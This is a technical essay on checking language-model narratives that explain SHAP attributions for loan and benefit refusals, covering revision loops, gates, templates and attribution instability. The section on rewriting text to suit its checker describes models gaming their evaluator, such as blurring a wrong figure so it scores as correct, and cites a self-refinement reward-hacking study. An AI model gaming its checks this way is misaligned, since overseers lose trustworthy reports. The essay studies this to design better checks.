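The first test was easier because each altered sentence had an original with nearly the same words. A narrator given a reversed attribution writes a new reason to fit it. If the table lists failing classes as improving a pupil's chances, the narrator might write an ordinary sentence about how setbacks can teach persistence.

He and Martens (a co-author of the earlier paper) later tried perplexity in a pilot experiment, found negligible differences between original and revised narratives, and dropped it. The pilot is weak evidence about false reasons, though, because the revisions mainly targeted ranks, signs and values and may have left the reasons largely unchanged.

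A more basic problem is that perplexity also depends on what people usually write and how they write it, so a misspelling or an unusual phrase raises it, while a popular misconception can have low perplexity. Suppose again that the loan model counts a clean payment record against applicants because many people with clean records had never borrowed before. "A clean record shows that a borrower is reliable" is a much more likely sentence than the true reason, but it is the wrong explanation of this model. Choosing explanations by perplexity would favour those that fit the same expectations that lead narrators to reverse surprising signs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues recommend perplexity only as a prompt for closer inspection, which seems right.

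### Subtracting an attribution and rerunning the model

The loan table doesn't support advising the applicant to choose a shorter term. Subtracting the term's contribution of +0.18 from the estimate of 0.45 gives 0.27, which is below the limit of 0.40, but 0.27 isn't the model's prediction for any loan the applicant could request.

The +0.18 is an average over the orders in which SHAP reveals the features. With only the balance known, the expected prediction was 0.28. If the payment record and the job always shift the prediction by the same amounts, the expected prediction with everything known except the term is 0.28 − 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.25. So even hiding the term wouldn't give 0.27, and a real application has to state a term. To find out what a shorter one would do, the lender has to enter it and run the model again. The results might look like this:

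| Term | Model's output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 0.45 | Declined |
| 36 months | 0.41 | Declined |
| 24 months | 0.24 | Approved |
| 12 months | 0.14 | Approved |

An applicant who followed the advice and asked for 36 months would get a second refusal.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of problem arises in lending. They trained models on three sets of credit data and listed the four features with the largest SHAP values for each refused applicant. They then worked out which single features the applicant could change to get approval. The table gives their results for logistic regression, as shares of all refused applicants.

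| Data | Could get approval by changing one feature | SHAP list included such a feature |
|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| German loans | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% |

About three-quarters of the refused German applicants had a simple route to approval that none of the SHAP lists included. This is partly because people can change only nine of the 36 features in that dataset. But limiting the lists to changeable features raised the figures in the last column only to 30%, 35% and 67%.

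The lists contained no useful feature for some applicants. In the FICO data, 37% of those refused would have had to change at least two features at once, and for 22% no change would have worked. The true figures could be worse, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, such as getting younger.

Advice about a feature can be bad even when the feature is useful. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Under a more complex model, cutting this to 66% would have led to approval, but cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have had to earn at least 581 less to get approval through a change in income alone. A narrator would be very unlikely to guess either result.

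### A right reason that leads nowhere

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, from November 2026, studied the same problem in decisions made by fixed rules. In one case, a family applied for public housing. Their assets were above the limit of $100,000, and they owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that their assets were too high. If the family brought their assets under the limit and applied again, they would be refused again because of the home.

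The study used seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). It drew 60 denials from each set, half with one reason and half with more. A reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. The standard prompt contained the rules, the request, the decision and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log.

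Because the rules are exact, the study could compute whether an explanation gave the person a way to get approved. A language model listed the facts that each explanation cited as reasons, and a program tested whether some change to those facts would lead to approval without altering the request. Such a change exists exactly when the cited facts include at least one changeable fact from every reason for the refusal. The author also labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic method on 95% of them.

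For denials selected because they had several reasons, 17,859 explanations under the standard prompt cited at least one reason in full. In 37% of these explanations, no change to the cited facts would have led to approval. Because of how the denials were selected, this figure isn't an estimate for real benefit offices. The share of explanations in which changing the cited facts could have led to approval fell sharply as the number of reasons grew.

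| Reasons for the denial | 11 smaller open models | Four open models with reasoning on | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

These figures make the explanations look better than they are, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it doesn't suggest. In a further test, three of the smaller models had to tell people exactly what to change, and their advice was applied as written. Between 81% and 86% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but those changes led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time.

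Models given only the case and the outcome have less to base their advice on than models that are also given the rules. Gemma-4-31B suggested a way to change the outcome in 97% of denials with the rules in its prompt and 58% without them. For public housing, the figure fell from 100% to 15%. The loan narrator has a similar limitation because its table doesn't include the loan model.

Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings barely distinguished explanations that offered a way to change the outcome from the rest. When asked instead whether changing the cited facts would change the outcome, GPT-6 Luna told the two groups apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

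Better input helped three smaller models more than better instructions did. Asking them what the person should change barely changed the share of explanations that showed how to reverse the denial. Asking them to name every rule behind the denial raised that share from an average of 31% to 73%, and giving them the complete list of reasons, computed from the rules, raised it to 95%.

### Is a template enough?

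These results suggest limiting the narrator to claims that a program can check. But a fixed template could restate the loan table with no risk of reversing a sign, and anything the narrator adds beyond the template is unchecked.

Some evidence favours templates. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer questions about short passages and used an attribution method to find the text that most influenced each answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. Its accuracy rose by 10 to 17 percentage points when it was given a template quoting the most influential sentence, but by only about 2 points when a language model had rewritten the evidence more fluently. The rewriting may have lost details that the template quoted in full, though this loss would matter less for a table of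 four features.

*Quality Without Usefulness* also found little benefit from prose. Language-model readers predicted whether changing the three most important inputs would raise, lower or barely affect an energy forecast. They were right 53% of the time when given only the SHAP values and 58% when also given a narrative, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A narrator can improve an explanation without adding any claims, by leaving out a trivial factor or explaining a flag that the applicant is likely to misread. But ordinary code can also select features by size, and a narrator's omissions need checking too.

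Readability is another advantage. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, found that people preferred explanations written by language models to highlighted words on all six qualities tested, including satisfaction and ease of understanding. But highlighted words are a weak comparison, and the result doesn't show that people would prefer these explanations to sentences produced by a template.

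Adapting the text to the reader is harder with a template, which needs a separate version for each audience. Musicco and colleagues' system adapts its texts to patients and clinicians, and the prompt for its reviewer rules out causal claims, treatment advice and lifestyle advice. By a standard readability formula, the texts for patients required about 12 years of schooling and those for clinicians about 17. But with a simple prompt that didn't mention an audience, one of the two language models wrote texts that required about 11 years, so the system's extra steps didn't make the patients' texts especially easy. The patients' texts also move changeable features up the order, which can suggest advice even if no sentence gives any.

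The best answer to the second half of the dilemma is to compute the evidence for an added claim before the narrator writes it. For advice, that evidence is a counterfactual, a changed version of the case that gets a different decision. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) has language models write explanations from a case and its counterfactual. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) does the same for recommendation systems and reports that the texts stay grounded in the computed changes, although their quality depends on both the language model and the method that finds the changes.

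The lender could add a row to the narrator's prompt such as "C1: same loan over 24 months, nothing else changed: approved". The narrator could then write, "We would have approved the same loan over 24 months", and cite C1. The sentence should stay in the past tense because the lender may change its model or its limit before the applicant tries again. The lender also has to check that the unverified income wouldn't block the new application. Even with the added row, the narrator can get the advice wrong. When the three smaller models in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* received a change that would work, their advice succeeded only 30% to 69% of the time.

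Once the lender has computed the advice, a template can also state it. The case for a narrator then depends on whether applicants understand its text better than a good template's text based on the same evidence. Causal reasons are hard to give with either one, because rerunning the model shows what it would predict, not why long loans fail. The lender can either leave such reasons out or have an expert write a short, approved reason for each feature for the narrator to copy.

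## Correcting, rejecting or replacing a faulty narrative

Suppose a check finds that a narrative about the declined loan reverses the effect of the payment record. The lender's software can ask the narrator for a corrected version, delete the faulty sentence, hand the task to a stronger language model or a person, or discard the text and send a fixed template. A gate is the rule that decides whether to show the narrative or take one of these actions.

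### Revising with a limit

A typical revision loop works like this:

1. The narrator writes a draft from the signals.
2. The software runs every check on the draft and lists the errors.
3. If the list is empty, the applicant gets the draft.
4. If there are errors and the narrator has revisions left, it receives the signals, the draft and the list, and writes a new version. The software returns to step 2.
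5. If the narrator has no revisions left, the software sends the template and stores the failed drafts for a person to review.

Step 2 repeats every check because a narrator that corrects a sign may then get the order wrong. The limit on attempts stops a narrator that never corrects its mistake from retrying until a faulty draft passes. Dou and Cao allow one revision, and Musicco and colleagues allow two. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) allows ten attempts at explaining a diabetes or loan prediction in a style that suits the reader. Successful runs needed 1.1 to 1.8 attempts on average, and 1% to 5% of runs never passed.

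### Reporting an error or explaining how to fix it

He and Martens tested what the feedback should contain. Their 100 starting narratives covered football awards, German loans, pupils' results, diabetes and strokes, with 20 from each dataset. An older DeepSeek model had written them, and the researchers chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. Five models then revised the narratives, at most twice each. In each run, one model did all the language-model work, including narration and extraction.

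The simplest of the five designs only reports errors. For the loan narrative, it would report a sign error for the payment record. Two designs also tell the narrator what to change, for instance to say that the payment record lowers the risk. Ordinary code writes these instructions in one design, and a language model condenses them in the other. The last two add advice on making the text flow better. The narrator always has the SHAP table, so it can look up the right answer even when the feedback doesn't include it.

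The table shows how many of the 100 narratives the extractor still flagged after two revisions.

| Model | Error report only | Instructions, condensed by a language model | Instructions, written by code | Condensed instructions and flow advice | Code-written instructions and flow advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
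| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

With Claude, the simplest design, which gives the model only an error report, cut the number of flagged narratives from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. GPT-5 also did best with this design, but the other three models needed instructions. Without instructions, DeepSeek failed to fix 14 narratives, and He and Martens blame unclear feedback for 10 of them. Having a language model condense the instructions made little difference, so code is the better choice because it is cheaper.

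Instructions for fixing an error can also prevent the fix. One narrative introduced its least important feature with "most critically". The feedback told Claude to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, but they were already in the right order, so Claude left the text as it was. A bare error report leaves the narrator free to change the misleading phrase instead. Claude did best with bare reports, but its lead is partly an artefact, because several narratives still flagged in the other designs were arguably correct and the extractor had misread them.

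Advice on flow reduced rank accuracy with every model, not only with Claude. Accuracy fell in nine of the ten combinations of model and design that included the advice, and in the tenth it ended where it had started. With Mistral it dropped from about 0.90 to 0.75 in one design and 0.77 in the other. The component that gave the advice received the narrative without the SHAP table, so it couldn't detect when moving a sentence would break the order of importance. These two designs also revised narratives that were already correct, which gave the narrator more chances to introduce errors. Some of the advice was harmless, such as adding "In contrast" before a factor with the opposite effect. A lender that wants smoother prose could limit the advice to such changes and run the faithfulness check after the last edit.

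### A vote, more rounds and more features

He and Martens next replaced the single extractor with a majority vote of all five models. The number of flagged narratives fell in 19 of the 25 combinations, for example from 3 to 1 for Claude with error reports. It rose in five combinations, four of them with DeepSeek, whose readings the weaker models often outvoted. Since the vote also produced the final scores, some of the improvement may come from fewer false alarms rather than better narratives.

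Allowing up to nine revisions helped less. With instructions written by code, flagged narratives across the five models fell from 42 to 27. Most of the drop came in the first two revisions, though Llama needed about six. According to the researchers, 23 of the remaining 27 were extraction mistakes, which more rewriting would not necessarily fix.

Longer explanations were harder to get right. When narratives covered eight features instead of four, rank accuracy after two revisions was 0.94 for Claude and 0.97 for DeepSeek, but only 0.80 to 0.83 for the other models, which misplaced about one and a half features per narrative on average.

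### Rewriting a text to suit its checker

In all these runs, the extractor that guided the revisions also scored the results. If it misses an error, the narrator gets no feedback about it and the score doesn't fall. Claude, as extractor, flagged only three of the texts it had revised, but the other 97 could still contain errors it missed, and He and Martens did not check for these.

Some changes made for the extractor also help readers, such as adding explicit ranks to the football narrative. Others could raise the score without improving the text. For example, replacing a wrong savings figure with "modest savings" would raise the score because a missing value counts as correct. If the extractor misreads the order of features in a correct narrative, the narrator may swap two of them in response, leaving an error in the final text.

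The study's only perfect score came when DeepSeek revised its own drafts and also read the revised versions as the extractor. Before any revision, those drafts had a rank accuracy of 0.978 with DeepSeek as the extractor and 0.915 to 0.945 with the other four extractors. Llama's drafts also scored highest with DeepSeek as the extractor, so DeepSeek may misread less often. But the study can't rule out that DeepSeek is better at reading its own phrasing.

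A checker's scores can diverge from human readers' scores when a model revises text using the checker's feedback. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with older models in which GPT-3.5 rewrote college application essays five times, with advice and scores from a judge that was also GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while human readers' scores stalled and then fell. This gap was smaller with GPT-4. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to those of the human readers.

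This is probably less of a problem with narratives, because the sign of an attribution is a matter of fact. The extractor in He and Martens' system also reads each version without the earlier ones, which should help.

Vineis and colleagues report perfect faithfulness for their system and leave faithfulness out of their human evaluation because it is "guaranteed by construction". Their narrator puts each number in a tag, and code compares the tagged numbers with the stored values. The perfect score therefore covers only the tagged numbers, and the comparison allows a tolerance of 0.05. If this is an absolute difference, the code would accept −0.02 for the job's +0.03, although the sign is wrong.

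*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) acknowledges the risk of circularity in its own system, where one model writes explanations, extracts the claims and checks some of them. The system compares numbers with code and uses settings that remove randomness from the model's checks. Comparing numbers with code guards against the circularity, but removing randomness only makes the model repeat the same mistakes.

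### What an independent check would need

The final scoring should use an extractor or judge that played no part in the revisions. Musicco and colleagues used a Qwen model as narrator and a Gemma model as reviewer, then scored the texts with a GPT model and separately with a rule-based extractor. The two scorers sometimes disagreed sharply. For texts from a rebuilt version of Explingo, the rule-based extractor found the right direction for 7.5% of features and the GPT model for 99.9%. The rules relied on explicit SHAP values and set phrases such as "raises" and "lowers", which ordinary prose often lacks. The scorer must therefore be accurate as well as independent, and a person has to read a sample of the texts on which two extractors disagree.

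People should also compare a random sample of accepted narratives with their tables, including those that passed at the first attempt, because any errors the checks missed will be in the accepted narratives. If they find no errors in 300 narratives, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted narratives are faulty. Adding some narratives with known errors would show whether the readers are paying attention. Counting the features and numbers before and after revision would show whether the narrator is passing the checks by leaving things out.

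*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that revise the code for drawings, recommends measuring how accurately a checker accepts or rejects outputs separately from how useful its feedback is. A checker can be good at one and poor at the other. According to the study, wrongly accepted outputs are especially harmful because they end the revisions too early.

### How many faulty narratives get through

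Suppose a narrator writes 1,000 narratives and 220 are faulty, about the rate Mermigkis and colleagues found for their best narrator. Suppose also that the gate catches 90% of the faulty narratives and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest.

| | Written | Rejected | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 220 | 198 | 22 |
| Sound | 780 | 39 | 741 |
| Total | 1,000 | 237 | 763 |

Of the 763 narratives shown, 22 are faulty, or 2.9%. In general,

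faulty share of those shown = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Here e is the narrator's error rate, c is the share of faulty narratives that the gate catches, and r is the share of sound ones that it wrongly rejects. With the same gate, the results depend heavily on the narrator:

| Narrator's error rate | Shown | Faulty among those shown | Rejected | Sound among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
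| 2% | 933 | 2 (0.2%) | 67 | 49 (73%) |
| 10% | 865 | 10 (1.2%) | 135 | 45 (33%) |
| 22% | 763 | 22 (2.9%) | 237 | 39 (16%) |
| 40% | 610 | 40 (6.6%) | 390 | 30 (8%) |

With a strong narrator, most rejections are false alarms. The table's figures for strong narrators may also be too optimistic, because their few remaining errors could be harder to catch.

Giving the 237 rejected narratives one revision would mainly reduce the number of applicants who get a template. If the narrator corrects 158 of the 198 faulty narratives and doesn't spoil any of the 39 sound ones, the gate then passes 187 of the 197 sound texts and 4 of the 40 faulty ones. The lender shows 954 narratives, 26 of them (2.7%) faulty. The faulty share hardly changes, but only 46 applicants get a template instead of 237. In practice, more than 46 would probably get one, because wording that causes one false alarm is likely to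 cause another.

### What stricter gates cost

The lender could tighten the gate so that it catches 95% of faulty narratives but also rejects 20% of sound ones. With the narrator that errs 22% of the time, this halves the number of faulty narratives shown for every 1,000 written, from 22 to 11, or 1.7% of those shown. But it raises the number of sound narratives rejected from 39 to 156. Halving the narrator's error rate and keeping the original gate would also leave 11 faulty ones, but would reject only about 45 sound ones.

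*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a strict gate that deletes individual claims. A program chose credit cards for a customer, and a language model explained the choice in a series of claims. For each claim, the model also listed the claim's type and the evidence, names and numbers it had used. Code checked these lists and kept only the claims that passed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 52.1% of claims passed at first and 54.3% after one revision, but the average number of claims shown to customers fell from 7.15 to 6.67. A second revision brought no clear gain.

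Many of the rejected claims may have been true. After the revision, all 841 of Claude's failing claims broke a rule about which kind of evidence each type of claim must cite. The code also compared numbers as text, so it rejected 2400.0 where the record had 2400.00. But it never checked the sentences themselves, so a false figure in them would pass if the model left it off the list.

Deleting claims can also remove the main reason for a decision, so the software has to check completeness again after every deletion.

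A crude check can also wrongly reject narratives. Pratama and Tseng say that their membership, direction and coverage checks need no language model. But a direction check based on the rules that Musicco and colleagues used would have rejected nearly all of the Explingo texts, although almost every direction in them was right.

Some systems send rejected cases to a stronger model. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a small model documented medical consultations. Its work passed the verification gate without help in 75.2% of cases, compared with 98.4% for a leading model. The gate was deliberately strict, and the study's own reference corpus failed its completeness standard. Sending only the rejected cases to the leading model cut spending on that model's writing by a factor of 3.4, but checking remained the largest cost.

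### Falling back on a template

Pratama and Tseng recommend sending a fixed template whenever a check fails. A clinical tool in *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) has a similar fallback. If the language model is unavailable or its answer breaks the format rules, code writes a short summary from the stored importance rankings and trends. But a false statement in the right format would not trigger this fallback.

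For the declined loan, the template could produce this:

> We estimated a 45% chance of default, and we decline applications above 40%. Your loan term (48 months) raised the estimate most, followed by your account balance (150 euros) and your time in your current job (one year). Your payment record (no missed payments) lowered it. We have not verified your income, but this did not affect our decision.

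The text is stiff, but it states every signal correctly. A chart would probably be a worse substitute for most applicants, since few people in the survey by Martens and colleagues could pick the right summary of a chart.

A template this good favours a strict gate, because wrongly rejecting a sound narrative only makes the explanation somewhat less readable, while wrongly accepting a faulty one gives the applicant a false explanation. However, the lender should record who gets the template, because narrators can make more errors for some groups than for others, and a strict gate would then send those groups the template more often. A sudden rise in templates would also show that an update had made the narrator or the checker worse, which applicants would be unlikely to notice.

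## How far the signal itself can be trusted

The template text for the declined loan repeats every signal correctly, but it describes the lender's model correctly only if the loan table does. Checks on the text can't establish whether the table describes the model correctly, because they all use the table as the reference.

### Two correct tables for one loan

To calculate a SHAP value, software has to predict the outcome as if some of the features were unknown. It usually fills the gaps with values from other applicants, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. The background for the loan table was all applicants. If the lender instead used only people who also wanted a 48-month term and were otherwise typical, the software would always fill in 48 months, so revealing the applicant's own term wouldn't change the prediction.

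| | All applicants as background | Only 48-month applicants as background |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Loan term | +0.18 | 0 |
| Account balance | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Payment record | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Time in current job | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Model's output | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both columns describe the model correctly. The first compares the applicant with everyone, and the second with people who wanted the same term. A narrator given the second column would call the balance the main reason for the refusal, and its explanation would pass every check.

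*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about refusal notices. Attributions that sum exactly account for the chosen comparison, but they don't show that the lender chose an appropriate one. An attribution for a group of related fields also doesn't show which field was responsible. For example, a positive figure for revolving credit could come from a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

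### Disagreements between methods

SHAP and LIME can also disagree, partly because SHAP values are shares of a total, while LIME's are coefficients of a fitted model. Of the 25 practitioners in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 18 said they paid close attention to the order of the top features, so they would count a different order as a disagreement.

Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their credit model. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but Kendall's tau for those eight was only 0.43, with the methods agreeing on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs. With so few features, a tau this far from zero would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The top threes shared one feature, and LIME's first feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

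These are average rankings, based on 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so some of the disagreement may come from the different samples. They also don't show how often the methods disagree about an individual applicant. But they cast doubt on the system's next step, which averages the two methods' scores and gives the narrator the top four features. Pratama and Tseng concede that averaging two conflicting orders doesn't produce a consensus, and suggest combining only the sets of features. A narrator could then name the main factors without ranking them.

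The cut-off at four features adds to the problem. Those four carry 72% of the total attribution on average, and the median applicant needs six of the 17 to reach 80%. A small difference in the scores can therefore change which features the narrator receives.

No single test can settle which explanation method is more faithful to the model. One common test keeps only the features that an explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a recent default or a very low income, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the default passes the first test, because the default is enough for a refusal, but fails the second, because the model would still refuse the applicant for low income. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation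 Faithfulness* proves that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Correlated inputs and dishonest lenders

When two inputs carry the same information, the division of credit between them can be arbitrary. If the loan data also listed the number of monthly instalments, which always equals the term in months, one model might use only the term and another the average of the two. Their predictions would be identical for every real loan. But the term would get +0.18 in the first model, while in the second the term and the instalments would get +0.09 each, making the balance, at +0.10, the top feature.

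Pratama and Tseng found something similar in their audit. In a logistic regression, the interest rate and a previous default were among the three inputs that raised the risk most. In their more complex model, an ensemble of five models, they ranked twelfth and sixteenth of 17. Pratama and Tseng explain that the lender's loan grade already reflects both inputs, so the ensemble can rely on the grade. A narrative based on the ensemble's attributions would leave out the previous default, even though it affected the outcome through the grade. They warn that such a notice may describe the model accurately and still mislead readers about the decision.

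One remedy is to group related inputs before calculating their contributions. *Navigating Disagreement* analyses one such method, by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, which combines several measures of credit history into one factor. The narrator's explanation can then include credit history as a whole, but not which part of it mattered.

A dishonest lender could exploit these weaknesses. Filling in features separately creates applicants who couldn't exist, such as one with a 48-month loan and 12 monthly instalments. Pratama and Tseng cite research showing that such artificial inputs can be used to fool both SHAP and LIME. A model can apply a discriminatory rule to real applications and a harmless one to inputs that look artificial, so that the attributions mostly reflect the harmless rule. An easier method is to include only 48-month applicants in the background, which could hide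 the effect of the loan term without changing the model. An auditor would need the model and the background data to detect either trick, because the table and the narrative would look normal.

### Repeating the calculation

Even an honest lender with a fixed method can get different attributions for the same applicant, because the software usually uses a random sample of the background data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, calculated each explanation five times with the same trained model and input, drawing a new sample of 100 background cases each time. For one refused German loan, the top three features in one run were all different from the top three in another.

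That example is extreme. With the same type of neural network, the top-ranked feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs on the German loans and on a diabetes dataset. On a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it stayed first in only 70%. Even confident predictions sometimes had unstable explanations. Many of the changes may matter little, since features swap ranks most easily when their attributions are nearly equal. Larger background samples tend to reduce the variation, though they take longer to process.

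Stable results can still be wrong for the lender's purpose. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the background data with a small set of typical cases. This made the runs agree much more closely, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the top three features usually differed substantially from those calculated with the full training data.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest variables tended to keep their ranks across models, while the others shifted. The study suggests that an unstable feature may be unsuitable for a refusal notice even if it ranks near the top. This seems too strict for a lender that uses one fixed model, because another model's reasons don't make this model's reasons wrong. But the shifts in rank do suggest that the stated reasons could change when the lender retrains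 its model.

### Why income changes direction

Pratama and Tseng also measured how often each feature's attribution had its more common sign, positive or negative, across 100 applicants. The share was 79% for the loan's size relative to income and 53% for income itself. They compare the 53% to a coin flip and treat it as evidence of unreliable attributions. They accept that some of the variation in sign may reflect a real interaction, since the effect of income can depend on the size of the loan.

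But the signs would vary even without any interaction, because SHAP compares each applicant with the background data. If a higher income always lowers the predicted risk, people with above-average incomes get negative attributions and people with below-average incomes get positive ones. One might therefore expect a share of 53% even from a perfectly consistent model, and that share doesn't show that any one applicant's attribution is wrong.

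Repeating the calculation for one applicant would be more informative. In the audited case, income had an attribution of −0.057. If 20 runs all gave values between −0.07 and −0.04, the direction would be clear for this applicant, even if it varied widely among other applicants. If the values fell on both sides of zero, a single run would not be enough to state a direction.

Averaging separate runs makes sign errors from random variation less likely. If the true attribution is +0.03 and the runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 7% of them will have the wrong sign. The average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.004, so it will almost never have the wrong sign. But averaging can't correct for an unsuitable background, because every run uses that same background. Hwang and colleagues measured changes in rank and in the set of top features, so their results don't show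 how often signs flip.

### Probabilities that are off

The probability in a narrative can also mislead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 45% of the applicants it gives a 45% chance of default do default. Pratama and Tseng sorted 500 applicants into ten groups by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with its actual default rate. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points, while their protocol allowed at most 5. Some high-probability groups were small, so chance may explain part of the gap. But the model was also consistently off at low probabilities, where most applicants were.

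Pratama and Tseng partly blame a training method that emphasises difficult cases. They say a standard adjustment on separate data would help, but they didn't apply it. The model also failed their stability test. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the estimate by an average of 7.8 points, so a slightly different figure on an application could easily reverse a close decision.

If a lender's model is poorly calibrated, "We estimated a 45% chance of default" is still true, because it reports what the model calculated. But "Of every 100 applicants like you, 45 default" is a claim about borrowers and could be far wrong. The lender's decision may still be reasonable if it chose its cutoff using the same miscalibrated estimates.

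### When to leave out a direction

A narrative can deal with the choice of background in a few words, such as "Compared with all our applicants, your loan term raised the estimate most." Random variation needs a rule that ordinary code applies before the narrator starts. For the declined loan, the results of many runs might look like this:

| Feature | Range of attributions | What the narrator may write |
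|---|---|---|
| Loan term | +0.15 to +0.21 | Raised the estimate most |
| Account balance | +0.07 to +0.13 | Raised the estimate |
| Payment record | −0.08 to −0.04 | Lowered the estimate |
| Time in current job | −0.01 to +0.07 | No direction |

The code could let the narrator state a feature's direction only if at least 95% of the runs agree on the sign, and use the word "most" only if the same feature comes first in at least 95% of them. If the ranges for the term and the balance overlapped heavily, the narrator could write that both raised the estimate, without ranking them. The narrator might misread the ranges, so it should receive only the last column.

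The explanation can leave out time in the job with little loss here, because an attribution with an uncertain sign is usually small. Telling the applicant "Your time in the job may have raised or lowered the estimate" would only confuse them. A large attribution with an uncertain sign is a more serious problem. A fixed template wouldn't help, because it would repeat the same unreliable signal. The lender would have to use more background data or investigate the model.

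The narrator should also withhold a direction if SHAP and LIME give opposite signs and the lender has no reason to prefer either. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results from repeated runs, but they leave how to explain the spread to non-experts for future research.

### Using a simpler model

Pratama and Tseng cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that, because of such failures, high-stakes decisions should use directly interpretable models. With a points-based scorecard, for example, the lender adds a fixed number of points for each answer. A narrator would receive the actual calculation, so no separate attribution method would need to be trusted.

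Even with a scorecard, the lender needs a reference to compare against before saying which answer lost the applicant the most points, and the split of points between correlated inputs can still be arbitrary. But anyone with the scorecard can redo the sum and see how the points were divided.

The main argument for using a complex model and explaining it afterwards is accuracy. Pratama and Tseng's test data contained 5,095 borrowers who repaid and 1,422 who defaulted.

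| | Logistic regression | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants declined | 570 | 40 |
| Defaults missed | 473 | 364 |
| AUC (chance of ranking a defaulter above a borrower who repaid) | 0.866 | 0.954 |

The ensemble would have declined 530 fewer good applicants than logistic regression, and most of them would presumably rather have a loan than a clearer explanation of why they were refused. But this comparison covers only one simple model, so it doesn't show that interpretable models in general would do this much worse. Logistic regression gives each numerical input a straight-line effect on the log-odds. The study didn't test interpretable models that allow curved effects, which might close much of the gap.

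A lender can also explain a complex model with counterfactuals instead of attributions. A counterfactual, such as the approval over 24 months, is exact however complicated the model is. It seems sensible to try the best interpretable model first and accept a complex one only if it is clearly more accurate on the lender's own data.

### American rules on refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if applicants may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. It sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

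Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. Most narratives therefore go beyond the minimum, and each additional claim could be wrong. Still, listing a factor as a reason for refusal implies that it counted against the applicant, so a lender shouldn't list one without knowing whether it helped or hurt the application.

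The comment is also relevant to flags such as "income not verified". A lender can't give missing information as its reason for refusal if it has enough information to make a decision. If a rule automatically refuses an applicant because of one factor, the lender must disclose that factor.

Under the comment, a lender can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people at or just above the passing score or for all applicants. It can also use other methods if they produce substantially similar results. The two comparisons can lead to different reasons, as the two loan tables did. Both assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a scorecard but not of a complex model. The comment doesn't mention SHAP, so a lender that uses SHAP has to show that its results are similar enough.

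*Navigating Disagreement* favours a reference close to the approval limit, because a notice should help people see where they fell short. It also shows how dividing a joint effect can hide a useful reason. In its example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. The applicant would then have no reason to check the figure for credit use, even though correcting a mistake in it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

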